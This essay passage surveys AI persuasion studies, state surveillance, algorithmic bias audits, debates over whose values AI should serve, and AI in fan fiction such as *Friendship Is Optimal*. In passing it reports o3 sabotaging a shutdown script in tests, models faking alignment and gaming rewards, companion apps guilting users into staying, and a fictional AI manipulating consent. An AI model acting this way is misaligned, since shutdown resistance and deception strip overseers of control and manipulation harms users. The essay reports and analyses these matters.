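The best large test of whether AI can steer opinion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

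The models changed people's minds. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up a month after some of the conversations, more than a third of the effect remained.

Giving the model details about a participant's background and views, or training it to use such details, increased its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by as much as 51 percent, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

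The result favours Doctorow on the value of personal data. If a stranger's profile adds less than a point to persuasion, it reveals little about how to change that person's mind. But he also doubted that machine learning made persuasion much stronger, and the experiments are some evidence against that view, since the models persuaded people without any personal data about them. The important decisions were about training and instructions, and the company that runs the model makes them.

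The experiments do not address all of Zuboff's argument. The personal details came from a questionnaire, which reveals much less than years of search and location records. Participants were paid to take part in the conversation, whereas most people can close an advertisement. The researchers measured opinions, while Zuboff wrote mainly about behaviour, which can be controlled without persuasion, for example by preventing a car from starting after a missed payment.

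### Governments that watch

Agre and Zuboff both thought Big Brother was the wrong picture of their subject. It is still a useful picture of government surveillance, although Agre's account applies there too. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used to collect information about residents, many of them Uyghurs. The system treated things like heavy electricity use or avoiding the front door as suspicious. The app also told officers what to enter and scored them on how well they completed their tasks, so they too were following a grammar that somebody else had written.

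Until recently, the main limit on this kind of surveillance was labour. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents, and still could not read everything they collected, whereas a language model could. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system, so the case suggests demand for such systems but doesn't show that one was used.

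404 Media reported in 2025 that US immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by photographing their faces. Facial recognition has often made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. American agencies also buy data that companies have collected for advertising. A report for the Director of National Intelligence, released in 2023, acknowledged that such purchases could reveal sensitive details about almost anyone. Agencies that can arrest people are therefore buying what Zuboff called behavioural surplus. Doctorow had warned in his 2020 summary that companies' files on people could be used to silence opponents of the established order.

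These purchases became an issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department in early 2026. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude already ran on classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military used a product.

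Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 26 February that the law had not caught up with AI. An agency can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life across a whole population. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case went on. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

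The two sides argued over who should set the limit on using Claude to spy on Americans. Both treated the capability as real, though nobody established that the department had used Claude this way. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. Within days, after criticism, it announced a revised version that ruled out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. That protection depends on OpenAI's contract, and another supplier could agree to different terms.

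## Haraway, Noble and Benjamin on machines that carry inequality

Governments and companies watch some groups more closely than others, and their systems also make more mistakes about some groups. Scholars of gender and race focused on these disparities. Donna Haraway offered an early theory of them in the 1980s, and other researchers began to measure them about thirty years later.

### Haraway's cyborg

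Haraway, a historian of science with a doctorate in biology, published *A Cyborg Manifesto* in 1985 and revised it for a book in 1991. A cyborg is a hybrid of organism and machine, and Haraway argued that medicine, factory work and modern war had already made cyborgs of everyone. She called cyborgs "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism". Armies and companies had paid for much of modern computing, and it mostly served their purposes. Her examples include the women in Asia who made the chips and the $84 billion the United States budgeted in 1984 for military command, control, communications and intelligence.

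Haraway called this arrangement the "informatics of domination". It depends on translating everything into code, including telephone calls, genes and a day's work. Once engineers have described things in this common language, their employers can take those things apart, measure them and exchange them.

Haraway disagreed with the many critics of technology who wanted to defend something natural against it, such as an original human wholeness. She thought no such thing existed to defend. The lines between people and animals, and between organisms and machines, had already blurred, and talk of a universal "man" had long left out most of humanity. She likewise criticised white feminists who spoke for all women, because they had left many women out. She argued that being female did not automatically unite women, and she preferred alliances that people choose. Her model was a group protesting against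 a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. She liked to imagine the group holding together witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists.

In *The Terminator*, released the year before Haraway's essay, an American defence computer decides to exterminate humanity, and the survivors unite against the machines. Haraway also wrote about military computing, but she did not think people were all on one side. A woman who assembles chips and a general who orders missiles have different interests, and a story about humans against robots hides that. She did not want to get rid of the machines either. She wrote that illegitimate offspring are often unfaithful to their parents, and she hoped people could turn the technology against the institutions that had produced it.

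Haraway's essay is hard to test. She presented it as an ironic myth, and its theory covers so much, from cruise missiles to word processing, that it doesn't predict which system will harm whom or how badly.

### Search results, speech and sickness

Safiya Noble, an information scholar who had worked in advertising, reported in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that pornography headed Google's results when she searched for "black girls" in 2011. Google had corrected that search by the following year, but similar searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned pornography. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal cite her finding that image searches for "doctor" or "scientist" brought up white men.

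Noble blamed Google's business model. Google ranks pages partly by how many others link to them, and it earns its money from advertisers. Pornography sites had the money and skill, which Black girls lacked, to rank highly in searches for "black girls". Google chose how to rank pages and could change the ranking when critics embarrassed it, so its usual defence that results reflect the web was only partly true. Noble wanted regulation and publicly funded search engines. Her evidence consists largely of particular searches on particular days, so it shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

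Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, was more interested in machines that look fair. In *Race After Technology* (2019) she wrote of a "New Jim Code", named after the Jim Crow laws that once segregated the American South. The term describes technology that reproduces old inequalities while people praise it as more objective than what it replaced. One of her examples, which Cave and Dihal repeat, comes from a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. His team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and when he asked his boss about African American English, the boss answered that Apple products were "for the premium market".

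The engineers in that story understood their goal, but in a case Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in October 2019, the goal itself was wrong. American hospitals wanted to give extra care to the sickest patients, but the program they used to choose them predicted how much each patient would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program rated the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients it selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

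Technical safety researchers would recognise this as a specification problem. In a commentary published alongside the study, Benjamin stressed why hospitals had spent less on Black patients, a problem that a better formula can't fix.

Language models have since allowed a stricter test of her idea about machines that look fair. In *Nature* in August 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared how five models, including GPT-4, judged people who wrote in African American English and in standard American English. The prompts did not mention race, and in one set of tests the paired texts had the same meaning. On average, the models gave the writers of African American English less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of those writers and 62.1 percent of the others. When asked to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death,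 they chose death for 27.7 percent of the writers of African American English and 22.8 percent of the others.

When the researchers openly asked the newer models about Black people, the answers were mostly favourable. Post-training with human feedback had taught the models to avoid open prejudice but had not reduced hidden prejudice, so a developer who tested only for open prejudice would have thought the problem was solved. The trials were artificial, and no court works this way. But employers do use language models to sort job applications, where a gap of a few points would affect many people.

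Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, including Hofmann, found in 2025 that language models also attached unflattering traits to people who wrote in German dialects such as Bavarian. The bias grew when the prompt named the group. Perhaps developers had trained the models to be careful about race but had not considered German dialect speakers.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known measurements in this field concern faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as male or female. The standard collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point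 scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". The table gives the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

An average error rate can hide nearly all of this. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for about 70 percent of Microsoft's mistakes. In one of the older collections, released by a US government agency, 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men. With that mixture, Microsoft's program would have had an average error rate of about 2.2 percent instead of 6.3, even if its error rate for each group stayed the same.

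Picture quality does not seem to explain the gap, although the European portraits were generally sharper. On the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, Microsoft's program misjudged 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not establish that skin colour itself was the cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training photographs. Their study also tested how well programs guess someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising a suspect.

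Naming the companies seems to have had an effect. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31 percent for the same group. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 programs that recognise individuals. Many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate programs showed no measurable gap when searching a database.

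Engineers can therefore narrow the gap, but only if buyers want them to. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported on the system that British police use to search a national database of photographs. Government-commissioned tests had found that, at one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04 percent of the time for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Police chiefs learned of the bias in 2024 and ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced it. A month later they reversed the order because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The Home Office said it had since bought a program with no significant bias. Noble and Benjamin would have expected the reversal, because the people who chose the setting were not the people it misidentified.

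### White robots and the charge of distraction

Cave and Dihal studied pictures of AI instead of programs. They noticed that films, stock photographs and manufacturers nearly always give intelligent machines white casings or white actors' faces, as with the Terminator and Ava in *Ex Machina*. They cite experiments in which researchers changed the colour of a small humanoid robot in photographs. Between 53 and 70 percent of participants assigned the robot a race that matched its colour, although they could have answered "does not apply".

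Cave and Dihal argue that Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and therefore imagines a superior machine as white, even in stories modelled on slave revolts. They also suggest that white robot servants let people picture a life of leisure with no people of colour in it. White designers may also be copying themselves, but Cave and Dihal think this can't be the whole explanation, because white authors have often given alien villains East Asian features.

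Cave and Dihal's evidence that AI is portrayed as white is much stronger than their evidence for why. A white plastic robot, for example, may take its colour from household appliances such as refrigerators rather than from ideas about race. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asked for more attention to gender and to the different forms that whiteness takes. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that portrayals can vary without being diverse, because white characters and machines get a broad range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

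Cave and Dihal also suspected that such images centre the debate about risk on dangers to white middle-class men. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had made a similar charge in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and called them a "distraction from the very real problems" with existing AI. One of her examples was software that estimated how likely defendants were to commit another crime. ProPublica had found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator", but that the threats had arrived for people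 who already faced bias.

Who worries about a danger may explain why it gets attention, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. An AI that killed everyone would kill marginalised people too. The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms is easier to test. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

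People can worry about a new harm without worrying less about an old one, but a government agency has limited staff to work on them. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks and not on bias. Crawford was right that one kind of harm can push another off an official agenda, although in this case concern about crime and national security did more to displace bias than fear of superintelligence did.

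Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division between researchers focused on present harms and those focused on the distant future a mistake. They argued that policies, research directions and partnerships set up for today's systems could shape how people handle much stronger ones, so anyone worried about the distant future has a reason to care about the present. Researchers on present harms could also use the other camp's forecasts. The British police case supports the first point, because officials who leave a known fault in a photograph search are unlikely to do better with a system that is harder to understand and more useful to them.

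*Bridging the gap* more modestly proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from law in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about extinction could both vote for compulsory outside testing, though they would then have to argue over what to test. Some groups have already moved towards this position. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes an organisation that works on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

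### Whose values?

Technical researchers often wrote of aligning AI with human values, and their critics asked whose values those were. Haraway's objection to the universal "woman" applies equally to the universal human. The researchers usually replied that this question came second, since nobody knew how to load any values into a machine reliably. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared arguing about the choice of values to planning the victory party before the revolution had any prospect of success.

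The two questions are hard to separate because a technical definition can contain an unstated choice of values. Suppose a program like the one ProPublica examined assesses two groups of 100 defendants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80 percent of the people the program flags will reoffend, and it catches 80 percent of those who will. But among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly flags 10 out of 50 in group A and 4 out of 80 in group B, or 20 percent against 5. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three measures equal. The company that sold the real program defended it with the first measure, and ProPublica attacked it with the third. The program could not satisfy both,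 and mathematics cannot settle which one it should satisfy. The recorded rates of reoffending are also disputable, because they depend on whom the police arrest.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition to try to give such decisions to everybody. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured together and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

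Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might prevail over a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would need wider agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to rule one out. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would stop safely or call a programmer. The programmers would get no bigger vote than anyone else, though he admitted that they would choose the starting point. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he advised against trying the plan with the first advanced AI.

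The plan partly answers the critics' question, since it counts small children and uncontacted tribes along with engineers, but its details raise the question again. For strong preferences to outweigh weak ones, somebody has to choose a scale for comparing different people's feelings. The plan also gives less weight to wishes that the AI can't predict well. If the AI understood some groups badly, as the face programs misjudged darker-skinned women, those groups would lose influence without anyone deciding to exclude them.

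The method of combining wishes can also go badly wrong. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg to a scheme in which everyone bargains and, if the bargaining fails, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99 percent, a randomly chosen dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Since that is below zero, they would do better to give the 1 percent the entire future in return for being spared.

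Yudkowsky also considered that most people might be selfish even when fully informed. On Arbital he suggested giving a veto to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each had contributed. They could only reject the result, not rewrite it, but the veto would still favour the people whose power Haraway and Benjamin distrusted. A commenter on the page listed other ways of weighting people, such as by their present influence or with the dead and the unborn included, and doubted that any was obvious enough for everyone to settle on.

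Nobody has built such a system, and the developers of language models mostly write the rules themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did as well at language and mathematics. Consultation therefore helped, although the company decided whom to ask and the participants all came from one country.

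### Harm from systems that no group controls

Noble and Benjamin wrote about machines that have owners, and they direct their remedies at those owners. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares this view with its rival by examining the published programmes of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded in 2021, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. Gebru's institute expects that people can reshape or refuse technology, and it wants communities that have had little power to be the ones who do this. Yudkowsky's institute holds that whoever builds a superintelligence gains power only briefly before the system takes over. On that account, a community could lose control of such a machine just as a company or an army could.

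*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the difference to the danger each field formed around, which was extinction for AI safety and inequity for fairness research. Fairness researchers did recognize harm that nobody intended, such as the harm done by the hospital program. But the hospitals could correct that program or stop using it as soon as they understood the fault.

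Haraway wrote that machines had become "disturbingly lively", and she expected cyborgs to be unfaithful to the armies and companies that produced them. She welcomed this, but did not consider that a machine that disobeyed its owners might treat the people they had oppressed no better. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 test runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and harmed nobody, but giving the model to a fairer owner would not have fixed this behavior.

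## Friendship Is Optimal and AI danger in fan communities

*Friendship is Optimal*, the best-known fan story about AI, is about a machine that never breaks its rules. A LessWrong member who writes as Iceman published the story in November 2012 on FIMFiction, a website for fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. The toy company Hasbro aimed the cartoon mainly at young girls, but it also attracted many adult fans, known as bronies.

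In the story, Hasbro hires a studio to build an online game that will make money from these fans. The studio's head, Hanna, is a leading AI expert. TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan wiki's guide to the story, says her team had to shut down Loki, an AI she made for an earlier game, because it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. She worries that a badly programmed AI will destroy humanity unless she builds a good one first. So she builds Celest-A.I., which runs the new game as the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. Hanna gives it a single drive, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies".

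### Which clause does the damage

Celest-A.I. learns what each player enjoys, then invents a way to move a human mind into the game permanently, which destroys the body. Many of the first people to "emigrate" are terminally ill. Others follow, and life outside the game gets worse as people leave necessary but unsatisfying jobs. Most of humanity emigrates, and a few decades later nobody is left outside. Celest-A.I. then takes the Earth apart for computing hardware and sends probes to do the same elsewhere.

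Each part of the design leads to a different result.

| Part of the design | What it was presumably for | What Celest-A.I. does |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy values | Happy players | Seeks the most satisfaction possible, which is easiest when it runs people's minds itself |
| Through friendship | A sociable game | Makes new minds to be each person's friends |
| Through ponies | Hasbro's brand | Turns everyone into a pony |
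| With consent | Nobody uploaded by force | Arranges people's lives until they say yes |
| A definition of "human" | Deciding whose values count | Treats all other life as raw material |
| No limit on resources | Nothing, since Hanna overlooked it | Turns planets into computers |

The pony clause is the silliest and least harmful. An AI that had to satisfy values through gardening instead would have just as much use for the planets. The friendship clause is worse than it looks. *Varieties of Doom*, a long critique of arguments about AI catastrophe, points out that the friends are full people, with the same moral worth as the human they accompany, but exist only to play parts in that human's life. One of them, Butterscotch, starts as a game character whom David, a lonely student, defends from bullies. After David uploads, Celest-A.I. gives her a mind of her own and removes the constant bullying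 from her past. Kanta Dihal's objection to stories about owning minds applies to Butterscotch more than to anyone else in the plot.

The most interesting trouble comes from the consent rule, which forbids Celest-A.I. to coerce people directly and requires them to agree in speech or writing before it uploads them or changes their minds. They don't have to be sober or understand what they are agreeing to. Lars, a businessman who backed uploading for the money, gets drunk on one virtual beer, and Celest-A.I. talks him into being uploaded. He spends a miserable month as a pony before he learns that Celest-A.I. could have altered his brain so that he enjoyed it. When he demands to know why it didn't set things up so that he would want to be altered, Celest-A.I. stares at him, and he realises that it did.

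A stricter rule requiring sobriety and full information would have protected Lars, but perhaps not the rest of the world. Suppose a town has ten people. One wants to leave at once. The second will leave when one neighbour has gone, the third when two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will leave only when the other nine have. All ten leave with informed consent, although nine preferred the town as it was. Checking each decision separately would not reveal this problem. Samuel Butler's machine owners were in much the same position as these townspeople.

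The definition of "human" has no effect until Celest-A.I. reaches other planets. It finds one alien species that few people would call human but that fits Hanna's definition, so it uploads its members. It destroys other species that don't fit. The last man on Earth refuses to upload, and Celest-A.I. accepts his refusal. Without having broken the rule, it begins to consume the planet shortly after he dies.

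### From LessWrong to the bronies

Readers who had never heard of instrumental convergence could learn most of it from this plot. Celest-A.I. takes matter because it needs computing power. Because rival AIs might interfere, it also deletes copies of Hanna's research from other people's servers and persuades programmers to emigrate if they know too much. A depressed programmer had accidentally created one rival, which was about to release a plague that would have fixed everyone's face in a smile. Bostrom used nearly the same example two years later in *Superintelligence*, where an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles.

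According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote *Friendship Is Optimal* partly to draw attention to AI research and safety. In his launch notice, which LessWrong lists with his later post *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), he thanked the forum's members for helping to edit the story. Steven Bukal, a LessWrong reader who commented on the draft, advised him to try it on bronies from outside the forum to find out which ideas needed more explanation.

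He also let other fans write stories in the same setting, and set up a group and a list of rules for them. In *Caelum Est Conterrens*, by Chatoyance, Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game, has to decide whether to emigrate and whether she can trust the AI inviting her. Iceman commented on an early chapter that he did not mind if Celest-A.I. spoke in a different voice, as long as it followed "her programming to its logical conclusion". So anyone writing a sequel under that condition had to work out what a powerful machine with this goal would do next. In Defoloce's *Always Say No*, as TV Tropes summarises it, civilisation has almost collapsed, and Celest-A.I. recruits a former soldier, Greg, to help it reach people who are now willing to upload.

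Yudkowsky had started a much longer piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in 2010, and he finished it in 2015. Its Harry has a scientist for an adoptive father and investigates magic by experiment. The story contains no AI, but some of its magic poses problems from AI safety. In J. K. Rowling's first book, a mirror shows people their heart's desire. According to its backwards inscription, Yudkowsky's mirror shows "your coherent extrapolated volition", the name of his plan for giving an AI humanity's considered wishes. Near the end, Voldemort makes Harry swear a magically binding vow not to destroy the world, and has to word it so that it does not backfire. Yudkowsky then left Harry surrounded by armed enemies and gave readers sixty hours to find a way out. If they failed, they would get a sadder ending.

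Some people concerned about AI thought the book was an effective recruiting tool. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to mathematics olympiad winners.

Noosphere89, in *Noosphere89's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, argued that the recruiting had worked too well. He claimed that the Harry Potter story and Iceman's had brought in a large number of people worried about AI, and that many arguments for doom were written like good fan fiction. On this view, the forum had fallen for the fictional evidence Yudkowsky warned it about in 2007. One commenter called the claim about the foundations of these arguments "pretty clearly false". Another, a self-described "doomer", had deliberately avoided reading the Harry Potter story for this reason. Noosphere89 then softened the claim, saying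 he was mainly worried about non-expert readers.

He gave no figures for how many people arrived this way. Even if most did, the argument for instrumental convergence would be no weaker, because Omohundro made it in 2008 independently of My Little Pony fiction. Fiction could still have misled readers by making one premise feel natural. In Iceman's plot, a single AI gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it, and a reader who enjoyed the story may forget that this premise needs its own argument.

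### Horror or wish fulfilment

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, that Iceman's story divided readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. He wrote that a typical reaction was that the story's world would be hell but "better than our world today". TV Tropes notes that some readers needed to be told the story was cosmic horror. *Varieties of Doom* argues that the story mainly makes readers want to live in pony heaven.

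Readers commenting on Chatoyance's sequel split in the same way over a small detail. When Síofra first starts the game, it pronounces her unusual name perfectly. One reader found this unnerving because the machine had given no hint that it already knew her. Another asked whether that wasn't how games were supposed to work.

Readers disagree partly about whose welfare to count. Almost everyone inside the game is healthy, ageless and fairly content, while the victims are aliens who appear only briefly, so a reader who judges the story by its main characters will see something close to heaven. Readers also disagree about whether an uploaded mind is the same person or only a copy. If it is a copy, Celest-A.I. has killed everybody who agreed to emigrate, and the happy ponies are other people. If it is the same person, most of them have gained a very long life. Readers can't tell from the story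 which is true, because the pony would remember having been human in either case.

The attraction also makes the story a better warning than the paperclip maximizer in one way. Bostrom's example does not show how a bad goal could win support, because nobody would want the outcome. On a science fiction forum, the post *Friendship is Optimal* praised Iceman's story as a perfect example of getting only the tiniest bit of an AI's design wrong. People would be slow to notice such an error if they liked nearly everything the machine did.

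### Other ways fans wrote about machines

Many fans who wrote or joked about AI had no interest in superintelligence. In December 2017 the comedy group Botnik published a chapter from an imaginary book, *Harry Potter and the Portrait of What Looked Like a Large Pile of Ash*. The group wrote it with predictive keyboards trained on Rowling's seven novels. Such a keyboard suggests several words that tend to follow the last few in the novels, and a person picks one. In the chapter, Ron does a frenzied tap dance and then starts to eat Hermione's family.

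People often shared the chapter as the work of a computer, but Botnik's writers had chosen the words for comic effect. Readers also laughed because the program could imitate Rowling's phrases but couldn't keep Ron in character. The chapter gave readers in 2017 little reason to fear that computers would replace novelists. Today's models are too fluent to produce that kind of comedy by accident.

The fan scholar Nicolle Lamerichs took such experiments more seriously in 2018. Her article *The next wave in participatory culture* treated nonhuman entities such as bots and algorithms as participants in fandom alongside people. Her framing differs from both Iceman's and Dahl's. A bot that joins in a community's writing may be welcome or annoying, and the fans must decide what they want from it. Any danger is to the relationships among fans, and a community can respond with its own rules.

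Other fan writers identify with the robot, as Hogerhuis discussed in 2026. The video game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), whose players control androids that can rebel against their owners, inspired thousands of fan stories. Many are about Connor, an android detective who hunts runaway androids and may end up joining them. In stories like these, the harm usually comes from people who own or mistreat a thinking being, and the remedy is to free it. The hero is an android who breaks its programming, which a safety researcher would call a failure of control.

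The evidence about fan communities before 2020 is thin, consisting mostly of a few famous stories, readers' comments, wiki pages by volunteers and a small amount of scholarship. *Friendship is Optimal* is easy to find partly because LessWrong members, who were already interested in AI, kept talking about it. Millions of people read and wrote fan fiction in those years, and most of their stories had nothing to do with AI. The surviving examples show that several framings circulated, but not which was most common or whether any of them changed what fans believed.

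### Iceman changes his mind

In 2023 Iceman said he no longer stood by his story as a forecast. As *Varieties of Doom* reports, he argued that language models work "nothing like" Celest-A.I., that they learn human values from text, and that they lack utility functions of the kind Yudkowsky's theories predicted. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and an agent with one always acts to get the highest score it can. Hanna's sentence about friendship and ponies works as a utility function because Celest-A.I. ranks its possible actions by how much satisfaction through friendship and ponies each would produce.

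The point about learning values does not count against the story. Celest-A.I. knows what people want better than they do and could explain why Lars's consent was worthless. It uses that knowledge to find the beer that will get him to agree. Bostrom made the same distinction in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that a commenter on *Varieties of Doom* quotes. An AI built to make people happy "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but doing what the programmers meant is not its goal.

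Iceman's case therefore depends on whether language models act on what they know. In an essay from the same year, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 did, since it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed the directions people intended rather than their literal words. This is evidence against the picture of AI as a literal-minded genie, which goes back to Wiener. Developers now give models instructions in ordinary sentences much vaguer than Hanna's, and the models usually interpret them sensibly.

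A model might still behave well for the wrong reasons. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks current models seem reasonably aligned, but that nobody knows how to ensure their goals are aligned and not just their behaviour. Models sometimes pretend to share their trainers' aims, and sometimes exploit a badly designed reward, as the racing boat did. Some have also broken instructions that they evidently understood.

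*Varieties of Doom* calls Iceman's retraction premature. It divides a capable AI into a part that has learned from human writing and a part that searches for actions that reach a goal. Even if the first part is kind, a deep enough search can steer it into rare, unkind actions, and deeper searches increasingly exploit accidental features of how the goal is represented. The essay nevertheless doubts that the first AIs as capable as people will be paperclip maximizers, partly because different models trained on data about the same world seem to learn similar concepts.

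Iceman was right that nobody builds a language model by writing a one-sentence goal into it. But his retraction fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents that developers have since trained by trial and error to finish long tasks. That training rewards results, so it brings back some of the pressure that drives Celest-A.I. Such agents don't necessarily have one overriding goal, though, and most finish their tasks without doing anything sinister.

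The story's treatment of consent remains its most relevant part, and the problem it describes can arise without a superintelligence. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that several popular companion apps often responded to a user's goodbye with guilt or another emotional appeal to stay, though the user could still close the app, as Lars could have refused the beer.

### The copying of Archive of Our Own

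AI became a more practical concern for fan writers when developers began training models on their stories. In 2023 Rose Eveleth reported in *Wired* that Sudowrite, a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, could reproduce the conventions of the Omegaverse, a genre of erotic fan fiction with an invented biology. The models had most likely learned them from fans' stories.

The largest collection of such stories is Archive of Our Own, which a nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works, runs with volunteers and donations. Fans began planning it in 2007, when a company called FanLib was trying to make money from fan fiction. They wanted a site that no company could sell or shut down, but they did not foresee that someone could copy the stories without taking over the site.

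In spring 2025 fans discovered that a user of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, had uploaded a dataset of about 12.6 million works from the archive. The user had copied everything visible without an account. The Organization for Transformative Works sent a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset. The uploader disputed the notice and put copies on other sites, and the archive had no way to recall them. Nobody has shown which models, if any, were trained on the dataset.

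The archive had already tried milder measures. In December 2022 it asked Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and whose data many developers use, not to copy its pages. It also limited how fast any visitor could download them. It told writers they could restrict their stories to people with accounts, but warned that this would not stop all copying. It allows stories written with AI if they are fan works and follow its other rules.

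Black and Jacobs (2025) discussed fan fiction and AI in terms of ownership and the gift economy, in which people give things away and expect something other than money in return. Fan writers usually hope for comments, friendship or another story. Many also avoid charging because they don't own the characters, and selling the work would weaken their legal position.

The argument from ownership is awkward for fan writers. They own the sentences they add, which is why the archive could send a copyright notice, but they rarely ask permission to use someone else's characters. If a rights holder objects, fan writers can appeal to fair use, as AI developers do. A court that narrowed fair use to stop the developers might also make fan fiction riskier.

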